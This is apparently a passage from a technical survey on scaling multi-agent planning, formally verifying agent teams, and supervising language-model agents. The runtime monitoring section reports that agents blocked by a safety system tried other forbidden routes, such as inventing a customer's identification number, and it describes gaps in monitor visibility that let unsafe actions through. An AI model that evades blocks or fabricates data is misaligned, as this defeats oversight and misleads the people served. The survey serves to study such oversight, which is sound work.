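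1. For each agent, CoRe builds a graph of all the ways its jobs could go. It includes another agent's action only where that action changes the reward. If a fine applies only when contractor 2 does job A, the graph has one branch for job A and one for everything else contractor 2 might do.
2. From these graphs it calculates the highest and lowest total reward that could follow each joint action.
3. It searches through the joint policies and discards any joint action whose highest possible total is below another's lowest. In the paper's example, one joint action leads to a total between 13 and 16 and another to exactly 12.5, so CoRe drops the second.
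4. Once two groups of agents have no jobs left that could interfere with each other, it plans for each group separately.

Any solution CoRe returns is optimal. Scharpff and colleagues compared CoRe with SPUDD, the solver behind the best earlier method for this problem, on 1,200 problems with two to four agents, three jobs per agent and horizons of five to ten. Each solver had 30 minutes per problem. CoRe failed on 3.4% of the problems that SPUDD solved, while SPUDD failed on 63.9% of those that CoRe solved. Only CoRe and a simpler version of it solved any of the four-agent problems.

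In another test, the agents formed a pyramid in which the first job of agent k could interfere with the first jobs of agents 2k and 2k + 1. Earlier methods had handled at most five agents. With ten agents and a horizon of four, CoRe solved about a quarter of the problems. The rest took too long even though the ten agents had only nine links, the fewest that can connect them, so a sparse graph isn't enough to make exact planning fast.

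### Bounding the best possible result for hundreds of agents

For much larger teams, planners have to use heuristics, which usually come with no guarantee of quality. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore calculate a limit on how much better than the heuristic's solution any joint policy could do on a given problem.

In the main test problem, houses stand in a row with one firefighting agent between each pair of neighbouring houses. At every step, each agent goes to the house on its left or right. Two agents at the same house put its fire out completely. Fire can spread from house to house, so over enough steps each agent can affect the whole row.

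The method splits the row into short segments and calculates the best value for each one, assuming that the rest of the row affects it in the most helpful way possible. An agent standing where two segments meet is assumed to always help both, although it can't be in two places at once. No real joint policy can exceed the sum of these values, which Oliehoek and colleagues call an *influence-optimistic* upper bound.

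*Transfer planning* is a heuristic that plans for a large team by reusing solutions to small problems. In tests with up to 700 firefighters and a horizon of four, its expected penalty for burning houses was typically 1.4 to 1.7 times a lower bound on the penalty of any joint policy. This ratio stayed roughly constant as the team grew. If the heuristic's penalty is 150 and the ratio is 1.5, for example, the best achievable penalty is somewhere from 100 to 150.

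The bounds were much tighter on Aloha, a benchmark based on a protocol for sharing a communication channel. The horizon was three, and values closer to zero are better.

| Agents | Heuristic's value | Upper bound on any joint policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −71.99 | −72.00 | 1.00 |
| 75 | −111.07 | −107.06 | 1.04 |
| 100 | −148.70 | −144.00 | 1.03 |
| 250 | −382.47 | −360.00 | 1.06 |

With 50 agents, the heuristic's average value over 10,000 simulated runs is 0.01 above its upper bound. Random error can explain this difference.

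Each segment still needs an exact solution. On one core of a 2015 server, computing the tightest bound for the largest firefighting segments, with five agents each, took 2,696 seconds. Computing a looser bound, which assumes the agents can see everything, took 3.3 seconds. Most segments of the row are alike, so a few calculations are enough for a team of hundreds.

The optimistic assumption causes the largest errors where neighbours can help a lot. In the firefighting problem, assuming perfect help at just one end of a segment more than halved its lowest possible cost. When Oliehoek and colleagues reduced the probability that two agents put a fire out completely, the optimistic value moved closer to the true one. They suggest adding this *influence strength* to the three measures that Witwicki and Durfee use for how closely agents depend on each other. Influence strength measures how much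 an agent's effects change the outcome for others, whereas the degree of influence counts how many different effects the agent can have.

The short horizons also make the problem easier, because in four steps the effect of an action can travel only a few houses along the row, so distant agents barely have time to affect each other. These results are therefore little evidence about performance with 700 agents on a fifty-step task.

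### Learning when influence fades with distance

Over long tasks, agents can still ignore distant parts of a network if effects weaken with distance. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning of Localized Policies for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2020) makes this idea precise for agents that learn from experience. In its model, an agent's next local state depends on its own action and on the current local states of itself and its direct neighbours. Each agent chooses actions using only its own local state and receives its own reward, between 0 and r, at each step. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ is less than 1.

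Let Q_i(s, a) be agent i's expected discounted reward if the team starts in state s, takes joint action a and then follows some fixed joint policy. The *exponential decay property* holds if there are constants c and ρ < 1 such that, for every agent i, every distance k and every joint policy, changing the states and actions of all agents more than k links away from agent i changes Q_i by at most

c · ρ^(k+1).

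Discounting alone is enough to guarantee this. Compare two starting situations that are identical up to k links from agent i and different beyond that. Effects travel at most one link per step, so nothing from beyond k links can reach agent i before step k + 1. Its expected rewards are the same in both cases up to step k. After that, they can differ by at most r per step, which after discounting adds up to

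r · γ^(k+1) + r · γ^(k+2) + … = r · γ^(k+1) / (1 − γ).

The property therefore holds with ρ = γ and c = r / (1 − γ).

This general bound is often too weak to be useful. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, Q_i is at most 10, and ignoring agents more than two links away could cause an error of up to 7.29. Getting the bound below 0.1 would require including every agent within 43 links.

The error is much smaller if effects also weaken at each link. Imagine a row of 100 servers, each with its own agent. A fault lasts one step and then passes to the next server down the row with a probability of at most 0.2, whatever the agents do. Each step with a fault costs that server's agent one point. A fault that starts k + 1 servers up the row can reach agent i only after k + 1 steps. It gets there with probability at most 0.2^(k+1), and by then its cost counts 0.9^(k+1) times as much. The expected discounted cost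 is therefore at most 0.18^(k+1). Adding up the effects of all servers more than k links away gives

0.18^(k+1) + 0.18^(k+2) + … = 0.18^(k+1) / 0.82.

For k = 2, this is about 0.007, a thousandth of the general bound. Agent i can therefore estimate its future costs from its own server and the two before it. If every server has two states and every agent has two actions, its table of estimates needs 4³ = 64 entries, whereas a table covering the whole row would need 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

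In the learning method of Qu, Wierman and Li, each agent learns a small table of this kind, and the team uses the tables to improve its policies step by step. Under some technical conditions, the policies approach a point where small changes no longer help, with an error of order ρ^(k+1). There may still be a much better joint policy that small changes don't lead to.

The method saves little if all the agents are close together in the network. When twenty agents draw on one budget, each is at most two links from every other, so cutting off agents beyond two links removes none of them. The method also doesn't apply without changes if agents react to a group chat, because a message can carry an effect across the whole network in one step.

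The decay property can fail if later rewards aren't discounted. For example, if faults also always pass to the next server, a fault fifty servers away reduces agent i's total reward as much as a fault next door. Branching can have a similar effect even when each link is weak. Suppose each server has ten others feeding into it, each of those has ten more, and so on. Each fault passes along a link with probability 0.2. If all the servers at some large distance are faulty, the probability that a fault reaches agent i's server is about 84%, however large the distance, so only discounting reduces the importance of distant servers.

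### Counting interchangeable agents

*Symmetry* can make some teams easier to plan for even when their interaction graphs are dense. If twenty interchangeable agents share a budget, the planner needs only the number of agents that spend each amount, not which ones.

Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, define agents in a group as interchangeable if they all have the same possible actions and observations, and if exchanging the actions or observations of any two agents never changes a probability or a reward. In their example, twelve interchangeable agents choose between actions a and b. There are 495 ways for eight agents to choose a and four to choose b, but all of them have the same result, so the model can store them as one pair of counts.

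Earlier work by Braun and others also used such counts inside the policies, so a policy had to specify what to do for every possible count of the group's observations. The number of possible counts grows with the size of the group, which made the number of policies exponential in the number of agents. Karabulut and Braun avoid this by letting each agent's policy depend on its own observations, as usual, and counting how many agents follow each policy. The table applies both ways of listing joint policies to twelve agents with two actions and two observations.

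| Horizon | Policies per agent | Joint policies listed agent by agent | Joint policies listed by counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4,096 | 13 |
| 2 | 8 | about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 50,388 |
| 3 | 128 | about 1.9 × 10²⁵ | about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ |

At horizon two, doubling the team to 24 agents raises the last column to only about 2.6 million, but it raises the agent-by-agent number to about 4.7 × 10²¹. Karabulut and Braun prove that an exact planning algorithm based on counting runs in time polynomial in the number of agents if the number of groups, the actions, the observations and the horizon are fixed.

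Counting helps much less with long tasks, because the exponent in the polynomial depends on the number of policies per agent, which grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Karabulut and Braun acknowledge that this exponent can become large and leave the problem to future work. They also find that the overhead of counting outweighs its benefit in small teams.

Twenty copies of one model that take similar tickets from a shared queue might nearly meet the two conditions. The three-agent coding team doesn't meet them, because swapping the actions of the agent that writes the interface and the agent that builds the web page changes the result. The team's graph is sparse but not symmetric, and the opposite is true of the graph for the twenty agents with a shared budget.

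### What decentralised control costs

Many of these methods save computation by having each agent act on local information. This can make the plan worse than one from a central controller that sees everything. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on systems with four components that wear out. Each component has its own agent, which decides when to inspect or repair it. The system works as long as at least k of the four components work.

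Bhustali and colleagues kept the systems this small so that a central planner could compute a nearly optimal policy to compare against. They trained agents with a wide range of learning algorithms. On average, decentralised agents did 0.3% worse than the central policy when all four components had to work (a *series* system) and 10.3% worse when one working component was enough (a *parallel* system). The best algorithm reduced the gap in the parallel system to 6.3%. The decentralised agents still generally did better than optimised maintenance rules.

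A simplified game with two components shows why spare components make coordination harder. Suppose each component fails with probability ½ unless its agent repairs it. A repair costs 1 point and a system failure costs 10. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

| Repairs | Expected cost if both components must work | Expected cost if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| One | 6 | 1 |
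| Both | 2 | 2 |

If both components must work, each agent should repair its own, whatever the other does. If one is enough, the agents have to agree on who does the repair, because each should repair its component only if the other doesn't. Bhustali and colleagues analyse a similar game and show that a common family of learning algorithms can choose badly in it. These algorithms compute the team's value from separate values for each agent, and so assume that the ranking of an agent's actions doesn't depend on what the others do.

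The series and parallel systems have the same interaction graph, since all four components affect whether the system fails. The difference between 0.3% and 10.3% therefore comes from how the reward combines the agents' work. A similar difference could arise among coding agents. If each of four agents has to fix a different bug, they can mostly work alone, but if there is one bug that any of them could fix, they need to agree on who will.

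One algorithm learned a decentralised policy 6.3% worse than the central one, so the best decentralised policy is at most 6.3% worse. At least 4 percentage points of the 10.3% average gap therefore come from the other algorithms' failure to learn the best decentralised policy.

Scharpff and colleagues avoided this problem by computing exact optimal policies for two contractors, both when they saw everything and when each saw only its own jobs. In about half of their random problems, limited information didn't reduce the reward. But in 1,000 problems where the contractors had to react to each other's delays to avoid traffic problems, it reduced the reward by about 33% on average and by up to 75% in some cases. These percentages can't be compared directly with those of Bhustali and colleagues because the tasks and rewards differ. Still, both experiments suggest that decentralised control loses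 little reward unless an agent's best action depends on what others see or do, in which case the loss can be large.

### Structure that the planner already knew

The main tests cover quite different combinations of team size, task length and solution quality:

| Test | Largest team | Horizon | Quality of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in and fan-out tasks (Witwicki and Durfee) | 4 | about 5 | Optimal |
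| Road maintenance (Scharpff and colleagues) | 10 | 4 | Optimal, if all agents see the full state |
| Firefighting (Oliehoek and colleagues) | 700 | 4 | Penalty typically at most 1.4–1.7 times the minimum |
| Aloha (Oliehoek and colleagues) | 250 | 3 | Penalty at most about 1.06 times the minimum |
| Component maintenance (Bhustali and colleagues) | 4 | Unlimited, with discounting | On average 0.3% (series) to 10.3% (parallel) worse than central control |

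None of these experiments combines a large team, a long task and a guarantee. Bhustali and colleagues note that others have trained agents for systems of up to 100 components, but those studies compare the agents only with simple maintenance rules, so nobody knows how close the results are to optimal.

The run times from 2011 and 2015 would be shorter on current computers, but faster hardware helps exact planning only a little because each extra step can square the number of policies. The 2026 planner of Al-Husseini and colleagues still took over two minutes on one small problem at horizon six and ran out of memory on another at horizon eight. Bhustali and colleagues also describe exact search for Dec-POMDPs as limited to small problems.

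The planning tests also leave out the first task in a real deployment, finding out which agents affect which others. The firefighting planner is given the fact that the houses stand in a row, and CoRe is given the conflicts between road jobs. Researchers often chose these problems because they had the structure the algorithm needed. The results show what a planner can gain from a correct sparse graph, but not how often real teams have such a graph or how easily a developer could draw it.

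An incorrect graph can also invalidate the guarantees. Suppose two coding agents edit the same configuration file, but the graph places them ten links apart. A learning method that ignores everyone beyond two links would leave out an agent whose edits take effect immediately, and the error could be far larger than ρ³ suggests. An influence-optimistic bound could be wrong too, because it allows only for the outside help included in the model. If agents can help each other in a way the model omits, the team might do better than the bound.

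Scharpff and colleagues mention several algorithms that try to learn which states are *interaction states*, those in which agents need to take each other into account. They point out that these algorithms can't guarantee the quality of a solution until they treat every state as an interaction state, which amounts to solving the whole problem by brute force. A rare interaction, such as two agents needing the same test server once a month, is especially easy to miss in a short trial.

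## Formal verification of many agents acting together

The most common automatic method of verification is *model checking*, in which a program explores every state the system can reach and looks for a violation of a stated property.

Suppose agents 2 and 3 of the coding team both edit the file that lists the project's dependencies, and they must never write to it at the same time. Each agent is always in one of three states:

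- idle (I)
- cleared (C), after checking that the other agent isn't writing
- writing (W)

An idle agent can become cleared only if the other isn't writing. A cleared agent can start writing at any time, and it becomes idle again when it finishes. Together the two agents have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states.

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about how a system changes over time. In this language, the property is

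G ¬(writing₂ ∧ writing₃).

G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The checker starts with both agents idle and follows every possible step by either agent:

| Steps from the start | New joint states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (I, I) |
| 1 | (C, I), (I, C) |
| 2 | (W, I), (C, C), (I, W) |
| 3 | (W, C), (C, W) |
| 4 | (W, W) |

The last state violates the property, so the checker returns the path that led there: (I, I), (C, I), (C, C), (W, C), (W, W). On this path, both agents checked before either started writing. A lock prevents this by combining the check and the start of the write into one indivisible step. The cleared state then disappears, and the agents can reach only (I, I), (W, I) and (I, W), so the property holds on every run.

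The lock doesn't guarantee that both agents get a turn. The formula G F writing₃, where F means "at some later step", requires agent 3 to write again and again. The formula fails because agent 2 could take the lock every time it becomes free, creating an endless loop between (I, I) and (W, I).

### Why the number of states explodes

Ten agents with ten states each have 10¹⁰ joint states. A checker that explores a million states per second could finish in under three hours, but with twenty such agents it would need about three million years. Model checkers can use compact representations to avoid listing every state, but on some systems these don't help enough.

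For agents whose programs are fixed, checking is PSPACE-complete in the size of the programs. Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge credit this result to Kupferman and colleagues in *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (2006). Checking needs only modest memory because an algorithm can guess a path to a violation one step at a time, storing only the current joint state and the number of steps taken. For ten agents with ten states each, these together take about twenty digits. By a standard theorem, the guessing can be removed while keeping memory polynomial.

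Checking is as hard as any problem in PSPACE because n agents can simulate a computer with n memory cells, with each agent holding one cell. The agent whose cell is in use updates it and hands control to the agent on its left or right. The team can reach a given state exactly when the computer's program reaches the corresponding result.

Each agent in this construction interacts only with its two neighbours, so the interaction graph is a chain with an induced width of 1. A chain made planning much easier when each agent chose once from a list of policies, but it doesn't lower the worst-case complexity of verification, because control can pass back and forth along the chain exponentially many times.

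### What a group of agents can force

Model checking in this form shows what could happen, whereas formulas in *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) describe what some of the agents can make happen. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have strategies that guarantee φ whatever everyone else does. For example, ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩ G ¬corrupt means that the supervisor alone can keep the database from ever being corrupt.

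Even if a group can't force an outcome, the other agents may be unable to prevent it. Suppose agents 2 and 3 each choose one of two file formats at the same time, and the build works only if the formats match. Neither agent can force a match or a mismatch alone, but together they can force either.

When agents see the full state, a checker can work backwards. Take the version of the file example without a lock, and suppose that both agents may act in the same round and can't control when their writes finish. To find out whether agent 2 alone can prevent simultaneous writing, the checker does the following:

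1. It starts with the eight joint states other than (W, W).
2. It removes any state in which every action of agent 2 might lead outside the set. This removes (W, C), because agent 3 might start writing before agent 2 finishes.
3. It repeats this until nothing more drops out, which here leaves seven states.

The starting state is among the seven, so agent 2 can guarantee the property. But it can do so only by never writing, because starting to write from any cleared state risks reaching (W, C) or (W, W).

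*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, shows that such checks take time proportional to the size of the game structure multiplied by the length of the formula. The game structure lists every state and, for each state, a transition for every joint action, so its size grows exponentially with the number of agents.

*On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) shows that, under standard assumptions, ATL model checking can no longer be done in polynomial time if the number of agents can vary and the input describes the transitions compactly. Van der Hoek and colleagues found that the problem is EXP-complete when the input is a short program-like description, similar to those that real model checkers use.

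Agents that see only part of the state cause more trouble. Their strategies have to prescribe the same action in situations they can't tell apart, and *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) notes that the backward method can't be adapted to this case. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) lists the complexity for each combination of information and memory, measured against the full game structure:

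| What agents see | Strategies use only the current observation | Strategies use the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Part of the state | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Undecidable |

Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published the first proof of undecidability in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. In their proof, agents 1 and 2 try to keep a condition called "ok" true forever, and each sees only one yes/no fact per step. Agent 3's choices split the run into branches, and neighbouring branches stand for neighbouring cells of a computer's memory. Agent 1 can't distinguish the branches in certain neighbouring pairs, so it has to act the same way in both. Agent 2 can't distinguish the branches in other pairs, so it is constrained in the same way. These constraints pass information between cells, and the two agents can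 keep "ok" true forever exactly when the computer's program never halts. As with the information forks described earlier, the difficulty arises because two agents have different private information.

If strategies can use only the current observation, there are finitely many of them. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the usual algorithm, which guesses a strategy, deletes the transitions it never uses, and runs an ordinary model checker on the rest. The number of strategies can still be huge. An agent with 20 possible observations and three actions has about 3.5 billion. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) stresses that this difficulty adds to the state explosion, and that such problems are hard in practice as well as in theory.

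*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) reports that allowing a fixed amount of memory doesn't change the complexity class. A language model's context window is a fixed amount of memory, so the undecidability result doesn't strictly apply to agents built on one. This helps little in practice, because even a short context has far too many possible contents to enumerate. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that some problems become decidable even with full memory if the agents can be ranked by how much they observe.

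Some safety questions take less computation to answer. Suppose a developer wants to show that agents 2 and 3 can't force a data leak. The developer can assume both agents see everything and use the backward method. If they can't force a leak even then, they can't do it with less information. This shortcut can't show that a supervisor *can* prevent a leak, since the strategy it finds might rely on facts the supervisor can't see. Agents that can't force a leak might still cause one by accident, so the developer also needs to check whether any run leads to a leak.

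### Checking agents one at a time

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* avoids building the joint states by giving each agent a contract. The contract specifies what the agent can assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs.

For example, three agents might work in a chain to update a live database. Agent 1 writes update scripts, agent 2 tests them, and agent 3 runs them. The goal is that no untested script ever runs on the live database.

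| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every script it sends has a label, "trial" or "live" |
| 2 | Every script it receives has a label | Every script it forwards with the label "live" has passed the tests |
| 3 | Every script it receives with the label "live" has passed the tests | It never runs an untested script on the live database |

Each guarantee provides the next agent's assumption, so the three separate checks together prove the goal. Suppose each agent has 100 states and each assumption or guarantee needs two states, "kept" and "broken". The checks then cover at most 200, 400 and 400 states, compared with 1,000,000 joint states. For a similar chain of twenty agents, the checks cover at most 7,800 states in total, compared with 10⁴⁰ joint states.

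Contracts can fail when agents depend on each other in a circle. If agent 1 promises to reply eventually if agent 2 does, and agent 2 promises the same about agent 1, both can keep their promises by waiting forever. Circular contracts are safe for properties such as "no untested script ever runs" if each agent keeps its guarantee at the next step whenever the others have kept theirs so far.

The method needs contracts that are small, true of each agent on every run, and strong enough to prove the goal. Small contracts don't always exist. In the chain that imitates a computer, a useful contract may have to describe much of what the rest of the chain computes. The proof also fails if the contracts leave out a connection between agents, for example if agent 3 can fetch scripts directly from agent 1's folder.

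A language model can't meet such a contract by itself, because nobody can prove that it will always label its scripts correctly. But ordinary software around the model can meet it by adding the labels, running the tests and refusing to forward a script that fails. The proof can then hold whatever text the model produces. These contracts can cover facts a program can check, such as whether a test passed, but not whether the script does what the customer wanted.

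### When a small team stands for every size

Some kinds of team have a *cutoff*, a size such that if the property being verified holds for teams up to that size, it holds for all larger teams too.

In 1995, Emerson and Namjoshi proved cutoffs for identical agents that pass a token around a ring in one direction. A cutoff is a ring size at which checking a property also settles it for all larger rings. A ring of two agents is enough for properties of each agent separately, and a ring of four is enough for properties of every pair, such as "no two agents write at once". If each agent has ten states, a ring of four has at most 40,000 joint states, counting the position of the token.

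The theorem requires that the token carry no information and that the property being verified not count exact steps. Language-model agents that pass their work around a ring don't meet the first condition, because the token then carries that work. If a token can carry different values, the general verification problem becomes undecidable, since the ring can act as a computer whose memory grows with the number of agents. A scheduler that only signals when each agent may act could meet this first condition, as long as the agents don't also communicate through shared files.

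Other cutoffs apply to identical agents that can help each other but never block each other. Suppose that in one run of a 1,000-agent team, an agent reaches the state "merged". A smaller team can have one agent assigned to each state that occurs in that run. Each agent copies the steps of whichever original agent first reached its assigned state, then stays there. If a step needs help from an agent in some state, the smaller team already has one waiting in that state. The smaller team can therefore reach "merged" too, and it needs no more agents than there are states an agent can be in.

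Copies of one language model that take tickets from a shared queue are identical, but the contents of their context windows give them far too many possible states for this cutoff to be useful. If software tracks each ticket through, say, four stages and the property concerns only those stages, checking four agents is enough. The argument fails if the agents use locks, because an agent that stays in the "writing" state would block all the others.

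### Runs with a simple shape

If agents send messages faster than others read them, the queues of unread messages can grow without limit, so the system can have infinitely many joint states. Even for two agents with unlimited queues in both directions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether they can reach a given state.

Restricting the shape of the runs can make the problem decidable. A run can be drawn as a graph with one node per event. Edges connect each event to the same agent's next event, and the sending of each message to its reading. Madhusudan and Parlato showed in 2011 that, for a broad class of systems, checking is decidable if it covers only runs whose graphs have tree-width (the induced width defined earlier) below a fixed limit.

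If an orchestrator calls a sub-agent and waits for the result, and each sub-agent may do the same with its own sub-agents, calls and returns are nested. The width is then at most 2, however deep the nesting goes. If an agent instead keeps n requests open and sends a new one whenever a reply arrives, each event is linked to another about n places later. The run forms a grid when drawn in rows of n events, so its width grows with n.

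Runs of a language-model system can have this simple shape if the system waits for each sub-agent to return. They may not if many agents work for hours and message each other freely, unless the developer limits the number of unread messages. Shared files can also add edges between distant events. Even with a limit on the width, each agent must still have a manageable number of states, so the proof would again cover the surrounding software instead of the model's reasoning. The worst-case running time of the verification can also be enormous.

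### What researchers have verified for language-model agents

Researchers have rarely applied these methods to teams of language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in such agents. Only two verified multi-agent systems, and both represented the whole team as a single automaton. One checked how a language model assigned tasks to factory robots. The other, AgentVerify, treated the language model as a component that could give any answer.

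A single automaton can show whether the team could reach a bad state, but if it includes every agent in detail, it has too many states to check. It also leaves out what each agent knows, so it can't show which outcomes a group of agents could force. Neither study used alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). Dantas and colleagues list ATL checking with perfect information as polynomial in the number of agents, but this is true only if the input already contains the exponentially large game structure.

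The count of two may be too low. One reviewer did the original screening, and when three of the review's authors repeated the search, they found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed.

Most of the studies concern single agents. One difficulty, even with a single agent, is translating requirements into a formal language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark called Planetarium, in which models translate planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for planning software. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but the translation had the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A checker given a wrong translation can report that a plan is safe when it isn't.

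GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better. Planetarium also tests task descriptions rather than safety rules. In a separate test of translation into temporal logic, accuracy was 44.4% without user help and 86.1% with it. If errors were independent, three contracts translated with 86.1% accuracy each would all be correct about 64% of the time.

Plan length is another limit. The verified systems in the review handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software-engineering tasks can take more than 100. AgentProof, a tool that checks diagrams of agent workflows, handled diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% violated a rule on human approval. But AgentProof needs the whole workflow in advance, and many agents decide each step as they go.

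Blocking unsafe actions doesn't necessarily mean that agents finish their tasks safely, either. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two open-weight models on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer transactions. A safety system blocked up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the *verifier tax*. When blocked, the agents often tried other forbidden routes, such as inventing a customer's identification number.

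Dantas and colleagues rate their certainty about the verifier tax as "very low", the lowest of four levels, because it comes from one study in a narrow setting. They give the same rating to the PDDL figures and to seven of their nine main claims overall. One study is enough to show that blocking bad actions does not always lead to safe completion, but not to estimate how often it fails to.

Agent-C, another system in the review, makes the model generate an allowed action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The verifier tax may therefore depend partly on whether a blocked agent gets a workable alternative, although the two studies used different models and measures.

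### Monitoring a run as it happens

*Runtime verification* checks only the current run, so it avoids the state explosion. A monitor reads events such as tool calls and approvals, updates its own small state, and reports a violation or blocks the next action. It can't predict what the agents will do later.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, which collects events from agents' workflows, tools and messages and gives each monitor only the part it needs. In one test, an agent was permitted to repair a system only after a recent approval and backup, and to send reports only if they contained no secrets and went to allowed addresses. One monitor tracked the order of events, and another checked the reports. Six of the 34 requests were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two through, but together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe requests.

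A monitor's view of events limits what it can decide. Ferrando proves that a monitor can give exact answers only if any two histories that look the same to it also require the same answer. In a second test, each report needed approval for its own incident. When the monitor couldn't see which incident an approval belonged to, it allowed a report about one incident based on an approval for another. When it couldn't see approvals at all, it blocked both legitimate reports.

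AgenticRV assumes that one central component receives all events and passes them to each monitor in order. This is a strong assumption when agents run on different machines. If an approval is timestamped 10 milliseconds before a deployment, but the two machines' clocks may differ by 50 milliseconds, the monitor can't determine which came first. Ferrando leaves synchronising clocks and reconstructing events across machines outside the model.

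To guarantee prevention, every action with an effect also has to pass through a gate that can block it. The gate has to handle actions one at a time so that it can track which earlier ones have finished. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistake from the file example and approve agent 3's write before agent 2's approved write has started.

The checks take little time. In Ferrando's benchmark, a tool call with eight trivial monitors took about 1.2 milliseconds. Waiting for other agents could take much longer. If twenty agents each make a two-second tool call and a single gate handles the calls one at a time, the round takes 40 seconds.

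A sparse interaction graph could shorten this wait. If each safety rule concerns only one file, each file can have its own gate, and agents that work on different files don't have to wait for each other. A rule about a shared spending cap would still need a single gate shared by all the agents that spend. Ferrando's tests don't show how well separate gates would work, because they used one monitor state per workflow and handled requests one at a time.

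## Mathematical arguments about the cost and limits of supervising many agents

A runtime monitor can enforce only the rules it is given. Supervising a team of agents also involves setting their goals, judging their work and deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. Four papers from 2026 argue that parts of this become resource-intensive or impossible when there are many agents or when they interact in certain ways. One, on agreement between people and AI agents, appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March. The other three are preprints with no sign of peer review.

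### Getting many agents to agree

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective has D possible situations and a function that scores each one from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

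In the coding team, one objective might be to protect customers' card details. Suppose agent 1 expects its interface to score 0.9 on this objective, and a human security reviewer expects 0.3. When the reviewer announces 0.3, agent 1 can rule out every situation in which the reviewer would have announced something else. Agent 1 then updates its estimate and announces the new one, the reviewer does the same, and they continue taking turns.

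Nayebi proves that in some cases, any way of communicating needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, however much computing power the agents have. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

Simple counting can explain such factors. Since b bits can distinguish only 2^b cases, specifying a score to within 0.01 takes about seven bits. If the objectives have nothing in common, each needs its own conversation. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may disagree about something different.

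The N² factor doesn't apply to every team. Suppose each of 20 agents privately knows one number, and the score is the average of all 20. One agent can collect the other 19 numbers and send the average back to each agent, which takes 38 messages even though there are 190 pairs of agents.

The basic bound is also small unless M or N is huge. For five objectives, 20 agents and ε = 0.01, it is about 13,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes, ignoring the constant factor. Nayebi gets higher bounds by restricting how the agents communicate. In the table, ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

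| Restriction on the conversation | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| None | M · N² · log(1/ε) |
| The agents' beliefs don't end up further apart than they started | M · N² · (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Each bit changes the odds by at most a fixed factor, and the agents first construct a common prior | M · N² · (D · ν + log(1/ε)) |

A *common prior* is a shared set of initial beliefs. The result in the last row also depends on some technical conditions on what the agents know at the start. It is the only row where the number of situations, D, matters. If 30 yes/no facts describe a situation, D is about a billion. With ν = 0.5, the same 20 agents and five objectives would then need about a trillion bits.

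Nayebi also shows that ideal reasoners can always reach agreement eventually. The proof has three steps:

1. While two agents still disagree, passing everyone's estimates around the team will surprise at least one agent within O(N) messages. That agent can then rule something out.
2. An agent can split D situations into smaller groups at most D − 1 times. With N agents, this gives O(N² · D) messages before they have a common prior.
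3. From then on, their estimates behave like a random walk with steps of about ε. Scores have to stay between 0 and 1, so the walk can't go on for long without agreement.

The total is O(M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²)) messages. The first term disappears if the agents share a prior from the start. Aaronson had already shown in *The Complexity of Agreement* that agents with a common prior can agree after a conversation of reasonable length. Nayebi (2025) points out in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that two such agents need O(1/(δ · ε²)) messages, regardless of the number of situations. With ε = δ = 0.1, this is around a thousand messages.

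These results assume perfect reasoning. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi gives a protocol whose running time is exponential in D. If two such agents must also be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners, the bound on running time is a number with about 19 trillion digits, even if they have a common prior and only need to agree very loosely. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

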